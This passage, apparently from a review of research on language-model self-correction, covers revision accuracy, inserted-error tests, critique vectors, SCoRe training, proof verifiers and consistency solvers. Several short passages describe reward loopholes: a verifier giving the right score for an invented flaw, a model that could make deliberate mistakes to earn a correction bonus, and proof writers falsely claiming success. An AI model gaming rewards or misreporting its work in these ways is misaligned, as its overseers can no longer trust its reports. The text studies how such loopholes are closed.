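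Tao and colleagues offer a general reason why revision shouldn't help. A model's first answer comes from the question and the model itself, so it adds no information about the correct answer. That is true, but a second pass can still help a limited reasoner if it draws a conclusion that the first pass missed. Joe, who believed that a box held thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, gets no new information by multiplying, but afterwards he knows that it holds 156 eggs. In the experiments, the models seldom benefited from a second pass on these tasks, though the large gains in some of Zhang's tests suggest that they can benefit on others.

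### Detecting an error and correcting it

A revision can fail because the model doesn't detect the error, or because it detects the error but can't produce a better answer. On the maths task, the models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. On the film ratings, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, so they could barely distinguish them.

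Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer was right, so it no longer had to detect errors itself. The maths task has four options, so a model that knows its choice is wrong can fix a third of its errors by guessing among the other three. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, no better than guessing, while Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B did worse than guessing, fixing only about 17%. All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models.

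*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, which correspond to the last three steps of checking the Friday infusion. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tested them on the 346 answers they got wrong. Each model had to say where it thought its error was, and this served as the hint.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
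|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected. This could happen because Li tested detection and correction with separate prompts, and a model asked to correct a solution can solve the problem again without first finding the mistake. So an improved answer doesn't prove that the model found its error.

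Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without them. Hints may have hurt the other two models by pointing to the wrong step.

Li also suggests that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because the few errors they make are deeper, such as misreading the problem rather than adding up wrongly. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could easily be as high as the others'. The models also classified their own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku rarely recognised that it had made any.

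Since Li tested only wrong answers, we can't tell whether revision would have raised overall accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat started with 470 right answers and fixed five wrong ones without a hint. If it had also changed six of the right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy would have fallen.

### The same error under another name

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors alone because they can't recognise them or because they never start checking. Chat software labels text by source, such as the user or the model, so Tsui could insert the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, the inserted reply is "The answer is 3," and the model ended its turn there. When the user's message contained the same false answer, the model explained that the answer is 2.

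Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but only 28.4% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 64.5%. This was the average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The test sets ranged from trivial sums to long solutions containing real mistakes by other models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

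The prompts in this test don't include an instruction to check anything. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and adding "But" or "However" reduced it by less. These words contain no information about the question, so the model must already have been able to correct many of the errors.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training text. Developers use collections of sample exchanges to teach models to hold conversations, and in most of the collections Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two collections that reasoning models wrote, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This may partly explain why reasoning models stop and correct themselves more often than other models.

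When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot therefore doesn't mean that models could fix two thirds of their real mistakes just by checking. A model's own errors often come from something it doesn't know or has misunderstood, while an inserted error may be one it would never make.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied what happens when a model is told to check its reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and kept only tasks where the model had failed to flag the error unprompted. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some versions, they first repeated the claim as a message from the user, a result from a tool, or a note from the system's memory.

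The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. At least one label had a significant effect in ten of the combinations, or nine after a correction for the number of comparisons. The significant increases in how often the model explicitly rejected the claim ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, labelling the claim as a memory raised the rejection rate from 0% to 86.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 16.7% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 53.3% to 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

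Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it inside Qwen's reasoning. The rejection rate rose only to 23.3%. Putting the repeated claim in brackets or other neutral markers raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, still well below the 70.0% with the memory label. Warning the model that its earlier reasoning might contain errors didn't help, and with two such warnings it rejected the claim less often than before, perhaps because a general warning doesn't single out any one statement.

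But rejecting the claim explicitly didn't lead to better final answers. Without a new label, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error but still reached the right answer in 70.0% of the tasks. With the memory label, its accuracy was 56.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-72B went from 76.7% to 80.0%. The models had often worked out the correct value silently.

Even so, an explicit correction can matter. Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient to come on Friday, then says Tuesday in its next message without comment. She may not realise that the first message was wrong, and may come on both days.

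Reasoning models had less to gain from a new label. In the maths tasks, gpt-oss-20B rejected the claim 76.7% of the time without one, and DeepSeek-R1 always rejected it in a small extra test. The benefit for other models also depends on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted a false claim in 70% of tasks, up from 3.3%.

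### What happens inside the model

Chen and colleagues found that models can recover from an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied this in four small reasoning models: three versions of DeepSeek-R1 and one Qwen3 model. On GSM8K problems, they began each model's reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue.

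In 55% to 78% of cases, the DeepSeek models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without openly correcting it in another 20.1%. So a person who reads a model's reasoning to check its answer can find a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

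The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. Phan and colleagues tested for memorisation by using new, unpublished problems, and for solving from scratch by hiding the question when the model wrote its final answer. Silent recovery still occurred in both tests.

Silent recovery was rare when the errors were the models' own. On GSM8K, it occurred in at most 1.9% of all problems, or roughly 5% to 11% of those where the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, depending on the model. Tsui's models did about as badly with their own errors, which suggests that tests with inserted errors overstate how well models can correct themselves.

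Phan and colleagues also looked for a trace of this ability in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations from runs where the model had silently recovered, then subtracted the average for ordinary runs where its reasoning had been correct. They call the result the critique vector. The words it makes more likely include "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

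Adding the critique vector to the model's activations while it worked made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting the vector made it worse. On GSM8K with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted. This is evidence that the vector causally influences correction.

The effect was smaller on ordinary tests. When Phan and colleagues added the vector on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the largest DeepSeek model's score rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Adding the vector also sometimes made a model reject correct reasoning. Asking a model to revise its answer involves the same tradeoff, because it corrects some errors and introduces others.

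Tsui found that two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have a separate direction in their activations that represents whether text belongs to the user or to the model. Changing the activations along this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" also prompts corrections, but seems to do so through a largely different mechanism.

### Choosing which answers to revise

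The wording of a request to revise can affect how much accuracy falls. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. The instructions that pushed for a change led to extra revisions, which made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

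A system could instead revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained a small program, called a gate, to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. The gate used signs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. A low-confidence answer isn't always worth revising, because the model may replace it with another wrong one. The gate has to predict whether a revision would help, which is harder than predicting whether the answer is wrong.

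The table gives accuracy in percent for four cases.

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |

The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B most, by allowing useful revisions and blocking harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision itself, so comparing the gate only with the first answers would overstate the gate's effect. In the two Corr2Cause cases, the gate blocked so many useful revisions that revising every answer would have worked better.

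Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each combination of model and test, but accuracy was still lower than that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't always show that the examples used to set up a gate were separate from those used to test it.

A clinic would need past questions with known answers to train a gate that controls when its assistant revises an answer. The gate could then work without any lookup, but only because someone had already checked the known answers against a reliable source.

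## What changes with a fresh context, outside evidence or a trained critic?

Instead of just asking a model to reread its answer, a developer can hide the earlier conversation from it, give it evidence that the first answer lacked, or train it to review better.

### Reviewing in a new session

When the clinic's assistant reviews its Friday answer, its context window may hold a long conversation in which Friday is already accepted as correct. The developer could instead copy the answer into a new session and ask the same model to review it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 texts, which were computer programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

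A reviewer could find more errors by objecting to everything, so Song used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the reviewer's objections that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds). The figures are percentages.

| What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text, in a new session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
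| The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Every reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors, although the matching software may have failed to count some correct findings. Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one (p = 0.004), but its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

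The first version of the paper claimed a larger advantage because it tested only the first of the three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2% and the single review 25.7%. In the second run, the single review was ahead. Song later excluded the single review's third run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output. Including that run would have made the new session's lead statistically significant.

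The model also reviewed the Korean texts in different languages, using Korean in the old session and English in the new one. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the model's score, because the matching software compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. So the experiment supports asking for a second review in a new session, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conversation.

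*Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers a possible reason why the earlier conversation matters. The experimenters took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again with different text in its context window. With a long added input, the model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it. It also used fewer words such as "wait" and "but". A long input may therefore make a model stop checking sooner, even when its reasoning up to that point is identical.

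*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier rounds accepted flawed versions of a proof seven times, while a critic with no history rejected all of them. Human referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. But on other problems, the system's critics accepted an incorrect proof and repeatedly rejected a proof that needed only minor revisions.

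A new session also loses useful background. In Song's experiment, the reviewer with the whole conversation found 18% of the errors about whether a text would work in its intended setting, and the reviewer in a new session found 13%. That difference is small and Song didn't test it for significance, but at the clinic the missing background could determine whether the reviewer catches the error. If the developer copies over only "Your next infusion is on Friday", the reviewer has nothing to check it against. The developer should also copy the leaflet and the rota, but leave out the reasoning that led to Friday. Song's third condition doesn't test this, because it added the original request rather than evidence.

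### Answering check questions without the draft

Chain-of-Verification, a method that Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides the draft from the model for only part of the review. The model writes a draft, then lists questions to test the draft's claims. In the version that most fully separates answering from drafting, it answers each question in a prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It then compares these answers with the draft and revises it.

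Checking an answer in a fresh context can help because a model that can see its draft may repeat the draft's mistakes. Suppose a model lists ten scientists born in Vienna and wrongly includes one from Prague. If someone asks only where that scientist was born, the model may answer correctly. In that case, it had the fact in its weights but failed to use it while writing the list.

The method is less suited to finding a joint inconsistency. The assistant could correctly answer "Is Dr Rao on site on Fridays?" and "Who must be on site for an infusion?" in separate prompts, but it would still have to combine the two answers. The method also takes its questions from the draft, so if the draft says only "Friday", the assistant may never ask about Dr Rao.

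### When the feedback is correct and the revision still fails

A model answering a check question can use only what it knows or has in its context window. CRITIC, a method Zhibin Gou and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds outside information. The model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, then uses the result to write a critique and revise the answer.

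The model still has to act correctly on what it learns. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this step alone by giving models feedback that was always correct and complete. The models had to write text that met exact requirements, and a program listed every requirement that a draft still failed to meet. Each model could revise up to eight times. The table shows the success rates of some of the 19 models on 480 cases of each kind of task.

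| Model | Exact word count and required phrases | Required words, often in set positions | Sentence count with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Two of the leading models of 2026 almost always succeeded when given correct feedback, so failing to use it isn't a general limit of language models. But Llama 3.1 8B did much better on word counts than the newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

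When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama reached the exact word count in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain the gap. When feedback asked one larger Qwen3 model to remove ten words or add twenty, the median revision left the word count unchanged in both cases. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few.

In 84.8% of the failed attempts at an exact word count, the model produced the same draft, character for character, more than once. When a model was repeating itself, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B became 42.2 percentage points more likely to write something new in its next revision, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49.2 and 5.0 points. For some other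 combinations of model and task, deleting the history made the model more likely to repeat itself.

A fresh context can get a model out of a loop without making it much better at the task. These failure rates may not apply to the clinic, because counting words is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens, and replacing "Friday" with "Tuesday" is a much simpler revision.

### Why examples of good corrections weren't enough

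Another approach is to train the model to correct itself. The obvious way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

The researchers made two sets of examples from the model's own work. One contained only attempts in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table gives percentages of all the test problems and includes SCoRe, the method they developed instead.

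| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Those pairs plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuning failed. The first is distribution shift. The examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, but training changed the mistakes it made, so it got better at correcting its old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model could learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it. When the examples included pairs in which both answers were right, the model's revisions stopped fixing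 wrong answers or spoiling right ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers during training and receives a reward for good ones. This deals with distribution shift, because the model always trains on its current mistakes. But behaviour collapse remains a problem, because a model that answers correctly and then repeats that answer gets as much reward for its second answer as one that corrects a mistake.

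SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, therefore has two stages. In the first, the model receives a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

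α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 in total, keeping a right answer earns 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. In principle, the model could exploit this by making a deliberate mistake and then fixing it. The results show no sign of this, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

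Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After SCoRe, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers, partly because the trained model had fewer left to fix. Both stages contributed, as the gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

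### Learning when to keep an answer

SCoRe trains a model to review its answer without any outside objection. In use, a person or program may argue that the answer is wrong, and the model has to judge whether the objection is sound. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, applied SCoRe to two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and tested them on 327 questions against 17 challengers.

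On a separate set of nine benchmarks, SCoRe raised average accuracy after a challenge from 50.0% to 53.2% for Qwen and from 19.9% to 31.5% for Gemma. The gains could come from better first answers or better handling of challenges. To separate the two on their 327 questions, Abbasloo and Cheng sorted the cases by whether the model, the challenger, both or neither had been right, then compared how often the model ended with the right answer in each group. By this measure, SCoRe didn't improve either model's handling of challenges.

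They then developed a method that trains the model by having it challenge its own answers. The model answers a question and, in a separate context, writes the strongest argument it can against that answer. It then decides whether the argument is right and gives a final answer. The model is rewarded for the first answer, the decision and the final answer, but not for the opposing argument, so it has no incentive to make that argument easy to dismiss. Giving up a right answer reduces the reward as much as rejecting a correct challenge.

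| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Ended with the right answer after a correct challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The trained models were much better at keeping right answers, but they missed nearly half of the valid corrections. To test whether they had only become less likely to change their answers, we can multiply the odds of success in the two columns. A model that was equally likely to keep its answer whether the challenge was right or wrong would score 1. Qwen's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1 and Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6, so both became better at distinguishing good challenges from bad ones.

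Whether the training helps in practice depends on how often the challenger is right. If exactly one side is right in each dispute, these figures imply that the untrained model does better once the challenger is right more than about 54% of the time for Qwen and about 63% for Gemma. A clinic whose nurses are nearly always right when they correct the assistant would be better off with the untrained models.

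### A verifier for proofs, and another for the verifier

These training methods rely on questions with known answers, but a mathematical proof can contain errors even when its conclusion is true. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

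This left a loophole. Suppose a proof leaves out a step, so the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier that gives it 0.5 because of an arithmetic error that isn't there would receive the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems in the verifier's report are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

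where the three factors measure whether the report has the required format, how close its score is to the mathematicians' score, and how good the meta-verifier thinks the report is. If the meta-verifier rates the invented arithmetic error at 0, the whole reward is 0.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to raise that rating, so we would expect some increase even if the reports hadn't improved. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

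When the proof-writing model had to assess its proof in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both parts, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails receives 0.24, but if it claims that the proof is perfect, it receives nothing.

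For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

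*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system, Aletheia, as extending the approach to research-level mathematics. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think and divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Small models can also benefit from this kind of training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that practised checking their own solutions also became better at checking those of other models.

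Research-level proofs are still hard to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared four systems on 21 proofs. Three repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. The fourth checked each step separately and found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs, but approved only eight of the eleven valid ones.

### Judging an answer and naming its flaw

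The verifier could give the right score for the wrong reason because judging an answer and explaining its flaw are different skills. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to compare them. A model writes several answers to a question, and the researchers select the best one in two ways. The first uses a model's predictions of which answers have flaws. The second uses a model's critiques, and the researchers choose the answer whose critique describes the least serious flaw. If the predictions select better answers than the critiques, the model can detect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

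Their measurements suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. On some simple tasks, such as addition and alphabetising words, using the critiques to select answers worked better than using the predictions. But the comparison favoured the critiques, because someone checked whether each critique was valid and nobody checked the predictions.

A similar gap appears in newer models. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models on writing court rulings, with access to the correct record and to a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they identified and rejected it in only 9%. When the instructions stated the judge's duty, the second figure rose to 25% overall. It rose from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5 and hardly changed for two other models. A model may therefore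 be able to name an error but not do so unless asked. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the models checked the record, because they may have remembered the cases from training.

At the clinic, a reviewer could replace Friday with Tuesday without mentioning that the rota is out of date. The patient would get the right answer, but the staff wouldn't know to update the rota.

Researchers who test LLM judges have to decide what counts as finding an error. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a judge that looks for outdated documents gets credit only if it names the right document and explains that a newer one has replaced it. A judge that rejected last year's rota because of a spelling mistake would get no credit. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar standard to software security flaws by inserting known errors into sound reasoning and testing whether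 a judge detects them.

### When the critic shares the author's blind spot

Running an unreliable critic many times helps only if the runs make different errors. Suppose the assistant's answers are right 80% of the time, and the critic accepts every right answer and 60% of wrong ones. An answer accepted once has an 87% probability of being right. If ten runs accept it and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 99.8%. But if all ten runs accept the same 60% of wrong answers, it stays at 87%, because the last nine runs only repeat the first result.

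Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint without peer review, turns this idea into a mathematical bound. Let G be the model's answer, T whether it is right, and S the critic's score. A further variable, Z, represents the blind spot, meaning the kind of question on which both the author and the critic tend to fail. Brilliant assumes that once we know G and Z, the critic's score tells us nothing more about whether the answer is right. It follows that

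I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I(T; S | G) is the amount of information that S gives about T when we already know G. The proof has two steps. Knowing both S and Z tells us at least as much about T as knowing S alone. But by assumption, if we know Z, adding S tells us nothing new, so S can't tell us more than Z does. The same limit applies to any number of critiques that meet the assumption.

The assumption is very strong. Whether an answer is right depends on the question and the answer, and the critic can see both. It might solve the problem again and notice the mistake, so that its score contains information that Z doesn't. The assumption rules this out. As Brilliant points out, the assumption also fails if the critic runs a program or looks something up.

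The bound doesn't establish Brilliant's further claim that many acceptances are worth no more than one. If a critic's verdict varies from one attempt to the next, averaging several attempts can reveal more than a single attempt does, up to the limit that Z sets. That limit is normally above zero. Brilliant defines a blind spot as an area where the model makes more mistakes than usual, so knowing that a question falls in one is a reason to doubt the answer.

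The general worry about shared errors is still reasonable, and there is direct evidence for it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised grading model was confidently wrong. Three language models graded the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these "errors" could be due to wrong human labels, but doctors had agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 labels for the medical questions.

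The text a critic reads can also cause it to miss errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it and a third judged the result. In 35% to 70% of the cases where a judge wrongly accepted a programming solution, it had tried only the test cases the other two models had suggested. When the judge reached the right verdict, the critic had nearly always worked through the problem itself.

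This suggests why a new session can help but may not be enough. It removes mistakes that come from the earlier conversation, but not those that come from the model's weights, such as an assumption that clinics usually give infusions on Fridays. A different model may not share that assumption, and the appointment book doesn't depend on it.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, try to make the second attempt less dependent on the first without a new session or outside evidence. The model writes a general description of the task, including the relevant quantities and rules, and then solves the problem again. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, this method raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, from 38.8% to 87.8%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer instead, lowered the score to 25.5%. Describing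 the task turned right answers into wrong ones on 2.0% of the puzzles, compared with 24.5% for Self-Refine.

The gains were smaller for models that already reasoned at length, averaging 5 points for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1 across five tests. Wan and colleagues don't measure whether the second attempt repeats misunderstandings from the first. It could, because the model sees its first answer when it describes the task. At the clinic, a good description would include the rule that Dr Rao must be on site, which would lead the assistant to check her schedule. But if the assistant overlooked that rule the first time, it might also leave it out of the description.

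## How are contradictions across many statements found and repaired?

A reviewer comparing the leaflet, the rota and the draft has only one conflict to find, but a clinic's files may contain hundreds of statements with overlapping conflicts, where fixing one can create another. Researchers have therefore paired language models with a separate program that tracks the conflicts. The model supplies statements and its confidence in each, and the program selects which ones to change.

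### Choosing truth values by weight

The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect statements that bear on the answer, from the model or from documents.
2. Label each statement true or false, and give the label a weight, such as the model's confidence in it.
3. List rules that connect the statements, such as "if this is true, that is false", and give each rule a weight.
4. Choose a final truth value for every statement so that the changed labels and broken rules have the smallest possible total weight.

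If lᵢ is the original label of statement i and xᵢ its final truth value, the program minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · [xᵢ ≠ lᵢ] + Σⱼ vⱼ · [x breaks rule j]

where wᵢ and vⱼ are the weights of statement i and rule j. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this problem weighted MaxSAT. In ordinary SAT, the solver has to satisfy every condition, but here it may break some at a cost.

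Suppose we give the leaflet's rule a weight of 0.9, the rota 0.8 and the draft 0.6. The two claims to settle can each be true or false, so there are four possibilities.

| Infusion on Friday? | Dr Rao on site on Friday? | What this contradicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rota | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | The leaflet | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | The draft and the rota | 1.4 |
| No | No | The draft | 0.6 |

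The last row has the lowest penalty, so the solver rejects the draft, which an AGM agent could not do after accepting it as new information. But if we lower the rota's weight to 0.5 because it is a year old, the first row has the lowest penalty and the solver keeps the Friday appointment. The method represents our reasons for trusting each document as numerical weights, which someone still has to set correctly.

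Repetition can also change the result. Suppose the files contain two reminder messages that also give Friday, each with a weight of 0.6. Rejecting Friday now means discarding a total weight of 1.8, so the solver rejects the rota instead. If the clinic's software wrote both reminders from the draft, the solver has kept a single mistake because it was copied.

### Where the rules come from

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early system of this kind, stored the answers that Macaw, a question-answering model, gave to questions about 85 animals and plants. It used 2,612 rules from databases of everyday knowledge, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". After each batch of questions, a solver changed the stored answers that clashed most with the others.

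The system could also put three stored answers into the model's context before the next question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. The table gives F1 scores for true statements, as percentages, after all the questions had been asked.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.3 |
| Reminders of the most relevant stored answers | 79.5 |
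| Solver | 85.8 |
| Reminders and solver | 86.6 |

The solver also raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, from about 72% to about 95%. A rule "if p, then q" applies only if the system labels p as true.

Macaw mostly erred by accepting false statements, a kind of mistake that such rules can remove. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. When it answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

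The experiment helped the solver in two ways. The rules came from outside the model, so they were external feedback. Kassner and colleagues also used the same rules to build the answer key, labelling some of the facts by hand and deriving the other labels from the rules. A solver that enforces those rules will therefore tend to move the answers towards the key.

The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Several weak rules suggested that an animal that has a tail and catches mice is a cat, and together they outweighed a strong rule against it.

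Writing rules by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses a second model to estimate them. This model, part of a system called ConCoRD, is trained to detect when one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the paper's example, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model marks these two answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

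ConCoRD multiplies together the odds of each belief, p / (1 − p), which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, a belief held with 60% confidence weighs about 0.41 and one held with 80% confidence weighs about 1.39. Three 60% statements that the infusion is on Friday would then weigh 1.22 in total, too little to overturn the rota at 1.39. The choice of scale can therefore change which document the system rejects, even when every confidence stays the same.

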